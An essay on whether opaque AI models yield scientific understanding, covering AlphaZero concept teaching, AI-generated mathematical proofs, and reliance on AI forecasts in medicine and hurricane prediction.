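Sullivan points out that a scientist can learn from Schelling's model without knowing how anyone programmed it or whether they used a computer. But the scientist does need evidence that real people move for the sort of reason the model assumes. There was none when Schelling introduced the model, so it showed how segregation could arise but not why it arose in any actual city. Social scientists found some limited evidence years later. Sullivan calls the lack of such evidence *link uncertainty*, and thinks that this, rather than opacity, is also the main limit on understanding from deep learning models.

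However, the comparison with Schelling's model is weaker than it looks. Schelling chose his model's rules, which anyone can state in two sentences, but a deep learning model acquires its rules in training and no one can state them. For example, a network that reads handwritten digits from black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels has about 10²³⁶ possible inputs. No one could list its answers to all of them, and there is no known short rule for working them out.

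Link uncertainty is also hard to reduce without finding out how the model works. In a well-known case, a program trained on hospital records learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it. This was true in the records because doctors had given the patients with asthma more intensive care. A hospital that used the program to decide whom to admit might have sent home some of the patients in most danger. The program's link to the world was faulty, and discovering the fault required finding out that the program treated asthma as a sign of lower risk.

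Sullivan's claim is plausible if "understanding" means something modest. An opaque model can reveal that two things go together, suggest a possible cause or help researchers decide where to look next, and any of these may improve their understanding of a subject. The claim is much less plausible if "understanding" means knowing why a particular thing happened. Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, asks when a scientist who learns a fact from a network also understands why it is true, and he takes his conditions from existing theories of understanding. There has to be an explanation, which he treats as an argument that leads to the fact and contains something like a law, a cause or a mechanism. The explanation must be at least roughly correct, and the scientist must accept it, have good grounds for accepting it and be able to reason with it.

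A weather network shows how hard these conditions are to meet. Its prediction rests on a kind of argument: yesterday had a certain temperature and pressure, tomorrow's weather depends on yesterday's in the way the network calculates, and therefore it will rain tomorrow. But the middle step does not state a law or cause. In a traditional computer simulation, that step contains the Navier–Stokes equations, which scientists also use to explain the behaviour of many other fluids. The network may in effect have learned something equivalent, but its users do not know whether it has. Beisbart compares them to someone who trusts that Berta knows where the party is without knowing where it is himself.

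Researchers sometimes find an explanation inside a network, which is one of two ways round the problem that Beisbart considers. One group trained a network on the orbits of the planets and showed that it had recovered Newton's law of gravitation. But Beisbart describes the result as "explanation in, explanation out", because the group had designed the network around forces between pairs of bodies and built in two of Newton's other laws.

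The scientist could also use the network itself to answer questions about what would happen under different conditions. For example, a forecaster could lower the pressure in yesterday's data, run the network again and see whether it still predicts rain. Beisbart replies that at best the forecaster and the computer understand the rain together, whereas the question was whether she understands it. That seems too strict as a general rule, since an engineer can understand a bridge even if she needs a calculator. Beisbart's better reason is that the forecaster's answers would come from running the network and not from an explanation of the rain, so she could say what would change but not why.

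Opaque models are more useful as part of a larger investigation. In a study that Beisbart discusses, Benedikt Knüsel and Christoph Baumberger trained a model on the record of global temperatures. It reproduced the observed warming only when the human influence on the climate was included. If the model represents the climate accurately, this supports the conclusion that people caused at least part of the warming. Similarly, a meteorologist can treat a network's storm forecast as a sign of what needs explaining and draw on her own training to explain it.

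### Teaching chess grandmasters what a machine has learned

In that example, the meteorologist already knows enough to understand the explanation. It is harder to see how people could learn ideas that nobody had before from an AI. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried this with chess. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind system that learned the game by playing against itself, without studying human games, and plays better than any person. It combines a neural network, which evaluates positions, with a search through possible continuations.

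The researchers assumed that a concept in AlphaZero corresponds to a set of weights, v, on the numbers inside the network. To find one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose in some position with lines it considered and rejected. If z⁺ stands for the internal numbers along the chosen line and z⁻ for those along a rejected one, they required that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, so that the weighted sum was never lower along the chosen line. (For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.) Among the sets of weights that met this condition, they looked for one in which most weights were zero, so that the concept would include as little irrelevant information as possible. No person had to say in advance what the concept was.

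This produced far too many candidate concepts, many of them familiar or useful in only one position. The researchers tested whether they could teach each concept to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero by training it on positions that exemplified the concept and testing it on others. To make sure it had something to learn, they used a version that initially chose the same move as the full AlphaZero less than 20% of the time. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then compared each remaining concept with patterns from human games and from AlphaZero's own games, and dropped the 27.1% that did not fit AlphaZero's games consistently better than human games. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both stages.

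Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took a test in three phases. Each first tried to solve 12 or 16 puzzles, four for each of three or four concepts. Next they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play. Finally they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

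| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the four participants went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). They did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error seems too small, because if each concept counts as one observation, no set of whole-number gains that fits their published results gives one below about 0.32. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept because it had so few participants.

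A more serious problem is that the study had no control group. The grandmasters may have learned particular concepts, or only that the natural-looking move in this test was usually wrong. The researchers addressed this possibility when they taught the weaker version of AlphaZero, by training some copies on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but they ran no such comparison with people. They argue that players of this strength always look for surprising moves, which is a fair point, but it doesn't replace a control group.

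In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster moves White's bishop straight to e3, a good square. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, tempting Black to attack it by advancing a pawn to h6, and only then withdraws it to e3. The position is now the same as the grandmaster's except that Black's pawn has moved one square. A few moves later, AlphaZero gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop, which players normally consider a bad exchange. White stands better because the pawn's move to h6 has left Black's king vulnerable, but would be losing if the pawn were still on h7. A player who sees this understands why the bishop should go to g5 first, because she can say what would happen if it didn't.

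The scores record only the moves, so they cannot show whether the grandmasters understood the puzzles in this way. The grandmasters' comments suggest that they at least followed many of AlphaZero's plans, but even the researchers found it hard to say what the puzzles for one concept had in common. The grandmasters may therefore have been able to use an idea that nobody could state, unlike the boy whose house burned down, who could state the explanation but not use it.

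Other ideas inside chess programs may be harder to teach. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examines a different network that plays at grandmaster level. The researchers could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in the network's early layers. Accuracy fell to only 50–65% in the deeper layers, which contribute most to its playing strength.

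### How mathematicians digest an AI proof

Mathematicians have an advantage over the grandmasters, because a proof is already an argument. On the day Alpöge released his code, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three new results that depended heavily on AI by how "digested" they were. The first shows that solutions of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without internal friction, can blow up, and it had a proof written for human readers as well as a version in Lean. The second concerns the Navier–Stokes equations and is separate from OpenAI's earlier result. Its paper was readable, and the strategy was broadly clear, which was to find an approximate solution by computer and then prove that an exact one lies close to it. But the paper still needed proper professional writing. The Riemann proof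 came last because it existed only in Lean, although Tao noted that mathematicians could at least ask its human author about it.

Mathematicians can digest a proof quickly. In early October 2026, OpenAI released a proof that there are no Landau–Siegel zeros. These are hypothetical zeros, very close to 1, of certain relatives of the zeta function that would have badly disrupted the expected pattern of the primes. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported on 5 November that mathematicians were already competing to find the simplest version of the proof. Ben Green, of the University of Oxford, worked out a reformulation in conversation with OpenAI's model Astra, and wrote that "no human originality is claimed". Several others used AI to simplify Green's version further. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, got it down to three pages. He said the proof got shorter because he was trying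 to use more elementary mathematics.

He was not aiming for brevity, which matters because a shorter proof is not always easier to understand. Sernau and colleagues greatly shortened the Riemann proof, but their version is still hard to read. Replacing advanced methods with elementary ones helps because, in Malfatti's terms, it connects the proof to things that more readers already accept and know how to use.

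Bryce Kerr, of the University of New South Wales, produced another version. He told Quanta Magazine that he generally does not read AI papers directly. He asks an AI to explain the new ideas, tries to fill in the details himself, and asks more questions if he gets stuck. He compared this to asking a human author to explain a paper. His method is close to what both sides in the debate about testimony recommend. The AI supplies the information that Kerr lacks, as Boyd's account requires, and Kerr does the work that Zagzebski thinks nobody else can do for him. Filling in the details also protects him from a false explanation, because he will probably be unable to complete an argument that does not work.

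Computer scientists have begun to work in a similar way. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a fast method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The main ideas came from an AI, and the three described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying them. Simplifying a proof requires knowing which parts the conclusion depends on, so doing it successfully is good evidence of understanding. People who only read the simplified proof still have to check whether they understand it.

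### How to tell that understanding has arrived

Readers cannot settle this by asking themselves whether they feel they understand. In experiments published in 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. After writing step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked, participants rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the *illusion of explanatory depth*. It was much weaker for facts, such as the capitals of countries, and for the plots of films.

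They suggested that people mistake what they can see for what they know. Someone looking at a lock can work out a good deal from its visible parts, and doesn't notice how little she could explain without it. A fluent AI explanation may have the same effect. While it is on the screen, each step seems to follow, and the reader can ask about anything that doesn't. A simple precaution is to close the window and write the explanation from memory.

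Writing out an explanation is not enough, because a reader with a good memory could repeat it without understanding it. Hills's tests therefore include cases that are similar but not identical to the original. To test whether a student understands the three-page proof about Landau–Siegel zeros, an examiner could remove one of its assumptions and ask which step would fail. The meteorologist's test might be to predict what a storm would do with different winds around it before she sees the network's prediction.

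The new cases should include some where the idea does not apply. Every puzzle in the final phase of the AlphaZero study illustrated one of the concepts, so a player could have improved her score just by learning to distrust natural-looking moves. A better test would mix in similar positions where the natural move is best. In the puzzle with the bishop, for example, the examiner could put Black's pawn back on its original square and ask whether White should still give up the queen. A player who understood the idea would keep the queen and could explain that the sacrifice depends on the pawn's position.

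## What is lost when a result is accepted but not understood?

Nobody has yet passed such a test on the whole of the Riemann proof. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Kevin Buzzard's remark in late November that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". McBurnett had earlier run checks on all the Lean proofs in OpenAI's October release, and admits to having understood none of them. If people can come to know theorems by running such checks, the question is what more they should want.

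### Answers and solutions

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution to one of the seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Four days later, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede replied in *After Math* (2026) that the company had supplied an answer but not clearly a solution. They cite the computer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* whose answer to life, the universe and everything is 42, though they grant that OpenAI gave much more than that.

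De Toffoli and Duede's argument depends on two notions of proof. A proof in the *logical* sense is the kind that Lean checks, and it secures certainty. A proof in the *intelligible* sense gives mathematicians ideas that they can explain to each other, connect with what they already know and use in further work. De Toffoli and Duede hold that a real solution needs both. The distinction used to matter little, because nobody could write out an enormously complicated logical proof without first having some of the ideas that explain why the theorem is true. AI systems can now produce such a proof that gives its readers hardly any of those ideas.

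In 1993 Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn complained that William Thurston's theorem on a large class of three-dimensional spaces had become a "roadblock rather than an inspiration", presumably because other mathematicians could neither rely on it nor expect much credit for completing the proof. Thurston's ideas were brilliant, but his published proofs were incomplete.

In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), Thurston measured mathematicians' success by whether they help people think more clearly about mathematics, not by how many theorems they produce. Tao quotes this passage, and De Toffoli and Duede cite the paper for their claim that mathematicians want understanding from a proof. In Thurston's view, the old dispute over the four-colour theorem was also about understanding, because few people seriously doubted the theorem but many still wanted a proof they could understand.

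De Toffoli and Duede dispute what should be called a proof or solution. They call OpenAI's Lean code a genuine and important contribution because it secures certainty. In later writing about the Riemann proof, they warn that formal proofs are "no panacea for error", but also say that many people regard them as the gold standard for establishing mathematical certainty.

The later essay gives another reason for wanting an intelligible proof. In principle, a mathematician can work through it alone and come to believe the theorem without trusting anybody. Someone who accepts the Riemann hypothesis because the code passed its checks has to trust programs, machines and other people's reports. The difference is smaller in practice because, as De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge, mathematicians constantly use tools from fields they do not know well.

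Whether to call the Riemann code a proof seems mostly a matter of words. If a proof had to be intelligible by definition, the same file could fail to be a proof today and become one next year just because somebody had learned to read it. It seems simpler to say that the code proves the hypothesis but does not yet explain it to anyone. De Toffoli and Duede's main point holds with either wording, because people who pose a famous problem usually want more than a yes or a no. They quote the Clay Institute, which says that a proof gives "not only certitude, but also understanding".

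### How an answer can spoil a problem

The answer to the Navier–Stokes problem has little direct use. The online mathematics magazine *Plus* reassured its readers that planes will not fall out of the sky, since engineers have long had ways of coping with the equations. Most of the problem's value therefore lay in what people would learn by working on it. Tao made this point on 5 September, when the result was still a rumour. *AI and Math Research*, a discussion on Physics Forums, quotes his warning of a "substantial opportunity cost" in turning a productive problem into an advertisement for some benchmark.

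Tao (2026) argues that mathematicians can run short of good problems even though anyone can invent new ones, just as a country surrounded by ocean can run short of drinking water. Finding the digit of π at position 10 to the power of ten billion, for example, would probably teach nobody anything. A good problem is slightly beyond the reach of known methods, so solving it takes a new idea, and recognising such a problem takes experience. Tao adds that even a rumour about a promising problem can now set off a rush to solve it with AI before the original project has developed. This gives researchers a reason to keep their best problems to themselves.

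Thurston had seen something like this without AI. He recalled in his 1994 essay that as a young man he proved one theorem after another about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a few years most other people had left the field, and some mathematicians advised students to avoid it because Thurston was cleaning it out. He did not think the subject was exhausted. He put the exodus down partly to the forbidding style in which he had written up his results, and he later tried to build up other people's understanding as he went along. (The theorem that annoyed Jaffe and Quinn belongs to this later period.)

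AI results seem to be having a similar effect. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) reports Tao's observation that people who obtain results by prompting an AI often cannot answer questions about them or give talks. Fewer seminars and collaborations follow, and few newcomers join the field. The paper also describes a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a transformation built from polynomials can be undone. Somebody found it in July 2026 with the AI model Fable. A brief calculation confirms it, yet Tao thought the bare construction looked like a "massive miracle", and he wrote out an explanation as an exercise.

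Tao's exercise also shows that an answer nobody yet understands need not spoil a problem permanently. Mathematicians had a three-page version of the proof about Landau–Siegel zeros within about a month. But few results attract so many keen readers. OpenAI's October release contained 722 papers on 372 open problems, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). Incentives probably matter more than the difficulty of the proofs. As long as mathematicians give most of the credit to whoever solves a problem first, they have little incentive to spend a year working out why somebody else's machine was right.

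### What a bare truth provides

In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026), a mathematician at MIT, calls an impenetrable solution "barely progress at all". Cohn gives the example of Shinichi Mochizuki's purported proof of the abc conjecture. Even if the proof is valid, it has had little impact because the mathematical community has not been able to follow it fully.

The comparison is not quite fair to the Riemann proof. When Cohn wrote, mathematicians could not use Mochizuki's theorem because they did not know whether he had proved it, whereas they now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true. plusbeauxjours' *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?*, a fact-checking page, points out that mathematicians can now state hundreds of theorems without the words "assuming the Riemann hypothesis".

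One of them concerns li(x), the logarithmic integral, which is a standard estimate of how many primes there are up to x. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld proved that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then for every x from 2,657 upwards the estimate is wrong by less than

√x · log x / 8π

where log is the natural logarithm. At x = 1,000,000 this allows an error of about 550. There are in fact 78,498 primes up to a million, and the estimate is out by only 130. Nobody can count the primes up to 10¹⁰⁰, but there the estimate is about 4.4 × 10⁹⁷ and the error is less than 10⁵¹, so about the first 46 digits of the estimate are right. This is now a theorem without any "if".

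The function li(x), which estimates the number of primes up to x, is larger than the true number in every case that anyone has checked, up to 10¹⁹. But mathematicians have proved that it becomes smaller somewhere near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶, and they could not have established this by computing more cases.

A mathematician who reads Schoenfeld's proof also gains some understanding, because she can say what would have happened if the hypothesis had been false. If a zero had real part 3/4, for example, the error would sometimes have reached roughly x to the power 3/4, which is 10⁷⁵ when x is 10¹⁰⁰. So she understands how the primes depend on the zeros, though not why the zeros lie where they do. Cohn's "barely progress at all" is too strong for a result on which so much other work already depended.

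However, it is easy to exaggerate the benefit of knowing that the Riemann hypothesis is true. People keep asking what the proof means for cryptography, and Key Material's *The Riemann hypothesis and cryptography* (2026) answers "nothing at all". Somebody also has to work with the method to find out whether it would settle related questions, because the truth of the hypothesis cannot show this.

### Two accounts of scientific progress

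Philosophers of science disagree more generally about what counts as scientific progress. Alexander Bird holds that science progresses by accumulating knowledge, while Finnur Dellsén holds that it progresses when scientists come to grasp how to explain or predict more of the world correctly. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) apply both accounts to results from AI and adopt Dellsén's. Each correct new result is progress on Bird's account, but on Dellsén's it is only *potential* progress until people can explain, criticise and build on it.

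The accounts describe October 2026 very differently. On Bird's account, mathematics may have advanced further on the day of OpenAI's release than in some whole years before it. If Dellsén is right, mathematics gained a lot of material that day, but the progress came later, when people such as Ben Green and Kevin Barreto worked some of it into a form that others could follow.

Neither description seems complete. A follower of Bird has to explain why a billion remote digits of π, supplied by an AI, would be such poor progress. The natural explanation is that some knowledge matters more than other knowledge, partly because it does more to help people understand. Dellsén's account has trouble with prediction. A meteorologist with an opaque storm model can predict more than before, but it is not obvious that she has *grasped how* to predict storms rather than just how to run the program. If running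 it is enough, then much opaque AI already counts as progress on Dellsén's account too.

If Grimm is right that understanding is a kind of knowledge, then Bird can also say that the Riemann proof leaves something important unknown. Bird and Dellsén would agree about what was missing and disagree only about whether mathematicians had made progress before they found it. Keeping track of what is still missing matters more than that disagreement for anyone deciding what to do next.

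### A record of what people understand

Heidari and Mohseni propose such a record. A *verified* finding is one that somebody has checked for correctness by methods the scientific community accepts, such as replication or formal proof. An *understood* finding is a verified one that members of the community can also explain, defend and contest. No single person has to understand all of it, but people must understand it collectively and be able to pass that understanding on.

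Researchers who published a result found by AI would state whether any human can explain why it holds. Those who relied on a result that nobody understands would have to say so, which would stop such results from spreading through the literature as if people understood them. Funders would pay for work to explain verified results, and universities would give credit for it. That work would begin with the results on which most others depend, those whose failure would do serious damage or be hard to reverse, and those that bear on what people should aim for.

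Under these rules, authors would no longer label Schoenfeld's theorem as assuming the Riemann hypothesis, but they would label it as relying on a result that nobody can yet explain. This seems useful for a reader to know, and an author could say it in one sentence.

A plain yes or no on whether a proof is understood would often be too crude, though, because people can understand part of a proof, as they already do with the Riemann proof. Rubinstein's guide, which marks what it leaves unproved, is closer to the kind of record mathematicians need.

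People are also poor judges of their own understanding, so authors might apply the label too generously. Heidari and Mohseni reply that others can catch false claims of understanding. Reviewers, examiners and audiences at talks can ask questions, and an author who cannot answer them without the AI does not understand the result. Finding out whether she used AI is much harder, so Heidari and Mohseni would test her understanding rather than police her methods.

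### More results and less understanding

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the cognitive scientist Molly Crockett warned in *Nature* in 2024 that AI could lead scientists to produce more while understanding less. They were mainly concerned about illusions of understanding. Scientists may think they understand a phenomenon more deeply than they do because an AI model predicts it well. They may believe they are testing every plausible hypothesis when they are testing only those that suit AI tools, as when a psychologist replaces human participants with a language model and stops asking about anything the model cannot imitate. They may also mistake an AI for a neutral observer, when its training data and its makers' choices have given it a point of view. Messeri and Crockett compared this kind of science to a farm with a single crop, which is productive but vulnerable to pests.

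Buzzard and his colleagues know that they do not understand the Riemann proof, so they are not under this kind of illusion. The risk of illusion is greater when a result comes with a fluent explanation. Tao makes a related point about proofs that AI has polished too well. In a human paper, an awkward remark or an unusually careful lemma often shows where the author struggled, and so where the reader should slow down. Without these signs, a uniformly smooth proof is harder to learn from, even though it is easier to read.

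One reply to Messeri and Crockett is that AI may widen the range of ideas that scientists consider. Jeannot (2026) has many worries about AI in science, but argues in *The Industrialization of Research* that systems trained on every discipline at once are well placed to connect them. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane, using tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had thought to apply to it. Heidari and Mohseni cite studies in which AI use was associated with a narrower range of topics across science, but they accept that this is evidence about current tools and that better ones might be designed to vary their assumptions.

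Another reply is that scientists have always depended on work they do not understand. Few physicists can derive all the results their instruments rely on. Heidari and Mohseni answer that when a physicist relies on a colleague, others can still question someone who understands the work, whereas an AI can take over a task and leave nobody who understands it. This is a good answer to the claim that nothing has changed, but it does not show that every such gap in understanding is harmful. A gap that people have labelled is probably less harmful than one they have not noticed.

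The best evidence for Messeri and Crockett's general worry concerns skills. In one experiment, programmers who used AI while learning a new software library later understood the library less well than those who worked without AI, and they saved no significant time. Chuma and colleagues mention a study in which experienced doctors routinely used AI during colonoscopies for a few months, then found fewer precancerous growths when working without it than they had before they started using it.

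### Practical losses and understanding for its own sake

Heidari and Mohseni begin with an imaginary oracle that always answers correctly but never explains its answers. It could supply a vaccine, but nobody could say why the vaccine worked, or carry on if the oracle disappeared. Extending the example helps separate practical losses from others. Suppose the oracle never disappears, warns its users whenever an answer might fail in new conditions, and applies every method to every problem where it is useful. The practical losses are those that these improvements would remove.

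Most of the losses mathematicians complain about would then be at least partly practical. Thurston, Cohn and Tao all want ideas that people can use again. Tao notes that many applications become possible only after mathematicians have fully digested a theory and given each result "its right proof rather than its first proof". These losses may shrink as AI systems take over more of the work of simplifying and extending proofs, as Claude helped do within days of Alpöge's release. Cohn's strongest argument is that people who lack understanding often ask for the wrong thing, so a correct answer does not help them. An oracle could suggest better questions, but people would still have to recognise that they were better.

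The most serious practical loss is the ability to notice when a result stops being reliable. In medicine or climate science, a model can be right for years and then fail because conditions have changed. Jeannot observes that theories people can interpret help them notice errors and know when a theory breaks down. A scientist who has only the predictions may notice the failure too late. This loss is smallest in mathematics, where the alarm has been greatest, because failing to understand a checked theorem creates hardly any risk that it is false.

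With the improved oracle, people would still not know *why* the zeros lie on a line. If that would be a loss, then understanding is good in itself. Pritchard thinks understanding has this value because it is an achievement. This is hard to prove to someone who does not feel it, but most people who care about a question seem to want more than a reliable yes. How much weight understanding deserves depends on what competes with it. Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without fully understanding how they worked, and it would have been cruel to make patients wait for an explanation. Heidari and Mohseni would likewise let doctors use a treatment that has succeeded in trials while researchers work out why, and they concede that this research takes money away from finding new treatments. Mathematicians can take their time understanding the Riemann hypothesis because nobody's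 life depends on how soon they do.

Some of the disappointment among mathematicians is about losing the work of finding a proof. Tao fears the loss of "lessons learned, insights gained, collaborations formed" on the slow way to a solution, and part of what he values is the activity itself. De Toffoli and Duede discuss the same idea through games such as chess, where the point of playing is more than winning, though they deny that mathematics is only a game. If an AI proves the Riemann hypothesis first, a mathematician who had hoped to do so loses that chance, and no explanation can restore it. She can still understand the hypothesis as well as if she had proved it herself, if somebody can explain the bound the proof depends on.

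## Does responsible reliance require understanding?

When an AI system forecasts that a storm may arrive in five days, a harbour master has to decide what to do before anyone explains the forecast to her. She relies on the forecast responsibly if her grounds are good enough for what is at stake. On one view, the system's record in careful tests can give her those grounds by itself. Critics reply that she also needs some idea of why the system is right, because otherwise she cannot tell when it is about to be wrong.

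### The case for tested accuracy

Doctors have often used treatments without knowing how they worked. They prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered its mechanism, and they still do not know exactly how lithium steadies moods in bipolar disorder. Aristotle observed that someone who knows only that chicken is good for people will do more for their health than someone who knows that light meat is good for them but not which meats are light.

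Convincing explanations have also misled doctors. For much of the twentieth century, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the muscles beneath it because they thought removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed that patients did just as well after smaller operations. Researchers also had plausible reasons to expect large doses of beta-carotene and vitamin A to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but in a trial, more of the people who took them got lung cancer than in the comparison group. In both cases, trials were a better guide than the explanation. If doctors refuse to use an accurate AI system because nobody can explain its answers, patients may suffer for the sake of explanations that could be wrong.

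Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that a doctor who uses a second program, such as LIME, to explain an AI's diagnosis needs a reason to trust the second program too. They think she should look for evidence that the diagnoses are reliable, of the kind that computational reliabilism lists. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, argue that if AI systems come to surpass doctors in accuracy and knowledge, doctors will have at least a presumptive duty to align their verdicts with the AI's.

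A Swedish trial shows what good evidence of reliability looks like. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report that researchers randomly divided 105,934 women due for breast screening into two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each scan, which is normal practice in Europe. In the other, an AI system sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and marked suspicious areas for them. The researchers followed the women for two years. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the raw counts.

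| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found in the next two years | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial mainly tested whether using AI would leave more cancers to appear between screenings. The rate of such cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept anything below 1.20, so the AI passed. They could not conclude that it *reduced* these cancers, although ecancer reported a 12% reduction. An earlier analysis of the same trial found that the AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

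It is also hard to tell from these counts how much the AI's accuracy benefits patients. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers, so most of the extra ones would presumably not have come to light within two years. Finding them early may save some women's lives and expose others to treatment they did not need. We could learn which happens more often from longer follow-up, but not from an explanation of the AI's risk scores.

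Nobody in the trial had to know why the system rated a scan as high-risk, but a radiologist who knew a great deal about breast cancer looked at every scan. The trial therefore supports relying on an opaque system used alongside experts, but not on the system alone.

Hurricane forecasters use a system that even its makers do not fully understand. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's WeatherNext Cyclones, which learned from decades of weather data and records of nearly 5,000 storms. Its grid squares are about 28 kilometres across, which most scientists had thought too coarse for predicting how strong a storm will get. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), how the model can be so accurate with so little detail is an open research question.

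Alet and colleagues fixed the model's design before testing it, and for each test year they trained it only on earlier years. For storms in 2023 and 2024, its five-day forecasts of a storm's position were wrong by 230 kilometres on average, compared with 370 kilometres for the leading physics-based system, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that up to 6 September 2026, DeepMind's track forecasts were also more accurate than the official ones from the US National Hurricane Center, by as much as 30% at five days. In October, conventional models at first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head for southeastern Louisiana. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that DeepMind's model predicted from the start that the storm would head for the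 western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore. An official who had ignored the model until somebody could explain it might have prepared the wrong coast.

A harbour master can use such a forecast without any explanation. Suppose closing the port would cost £1 million and would prevent all of the £20 million loss that a storm would cause if it hit the open port. She should close if the chance of a hit is above 1/20, or 5%. DeepMind's model can generate 1,000 scenarios for each storm. If 80 of them bring damaging winds to the port, the chance is about 8%, so staying open has an expected cost of £1.6 million and she should close. With only 50 scenarios, each one would change the estimate by two percentage points, which is too coarse to tell a 4% risk from a 6% one.

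The calculation works only if damaging winds arrive in about 8% of the cases where the model gives them an 8% chance. Alet and colleagues also checked this and found the probabilities generally accurate, though slightly overconfident for stronger winds. So the harbour master can learn from the model's record how far to trust its probabilities without needing to know why the storm will turn.

### When the record stops applying

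She does need to know that the record applies to *this* storm. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) tested Pangu-Weather, an earlier AI model from China, on storms from 2020 to 2024. The model predicted tracks better than physics-based models overall but did worse on the rare storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023. Its average record would have misled anyone whose port was in danger only if the storm turned suddenly.

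Newer AI models seem to forecast unusual weather better. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested FGN, a close relative of DeepMind's cyclone model. FGN located about 90% of the 41 storms compared from 2025 more accurately than the European Centre's physics-based system, though it tended to underestimate the strongest winds. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) found that AI models that give a range of outcomes also forecast record-breaking heat better than physics-based models. They attribute many of the earlier failures to unsuitable tests, which compared single forecasts that were not designed to predict the same thing.

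These researchers found the models' strengths and weaknesses by testing them separately on difficult cases, without needing to know how the models worked. But they had to know enough about the weather to guess which cases might be difficult. Someone who saw storms only as lines on a map might not have thought to test the sudden turns separately.

*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* discusses *gray swans*, which are weather events that are physically possible but too rare to appear in the historical record. Researchers can test indirectly whether a model could predict such events by leaving extremes that did happen out of its training data. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun and colleagues trained a model without any storms in the three strongest categories. It predicted everyday weather about as well as a model trained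 with those storms, but it could not accurately forecast storms in the strongest category. A model trained without strong storms from just one ocean basin did somewhat better there, apparently because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. Experiments like these give some idea of how far a model can go beyond its data, but they can only test it on events that have already happened.

A forecaster soon finds out where a storm went, but when doctors act on a prediction, their actions can change the outcome and so hide the mistake, as happened with the pneumonia program that rated asthma patients as low-risk. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* how close hospitals came to trying such a program. In the mid-1990s, a research project compared several methods of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those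 at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, given one patient who died and one who survived, the best network rated the patient who died as higher-risk 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method.

A third program, which used rules that people could read, contained the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The researchers assumed that the network had learned the same thing from the same records. They could have corrected that one fault, but they gave up on the network because they could not tell what else it had learned. For example, it might have rated pregnant women as low-risk because doctors had treated them more intensively too.

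Testing the network on more patients from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem, because asthma patients in the test data had also gone to intensive care and most had survived. The network would have scored higher for making a mistake that could have killed patients if doctors had used it to decide whom to send home.

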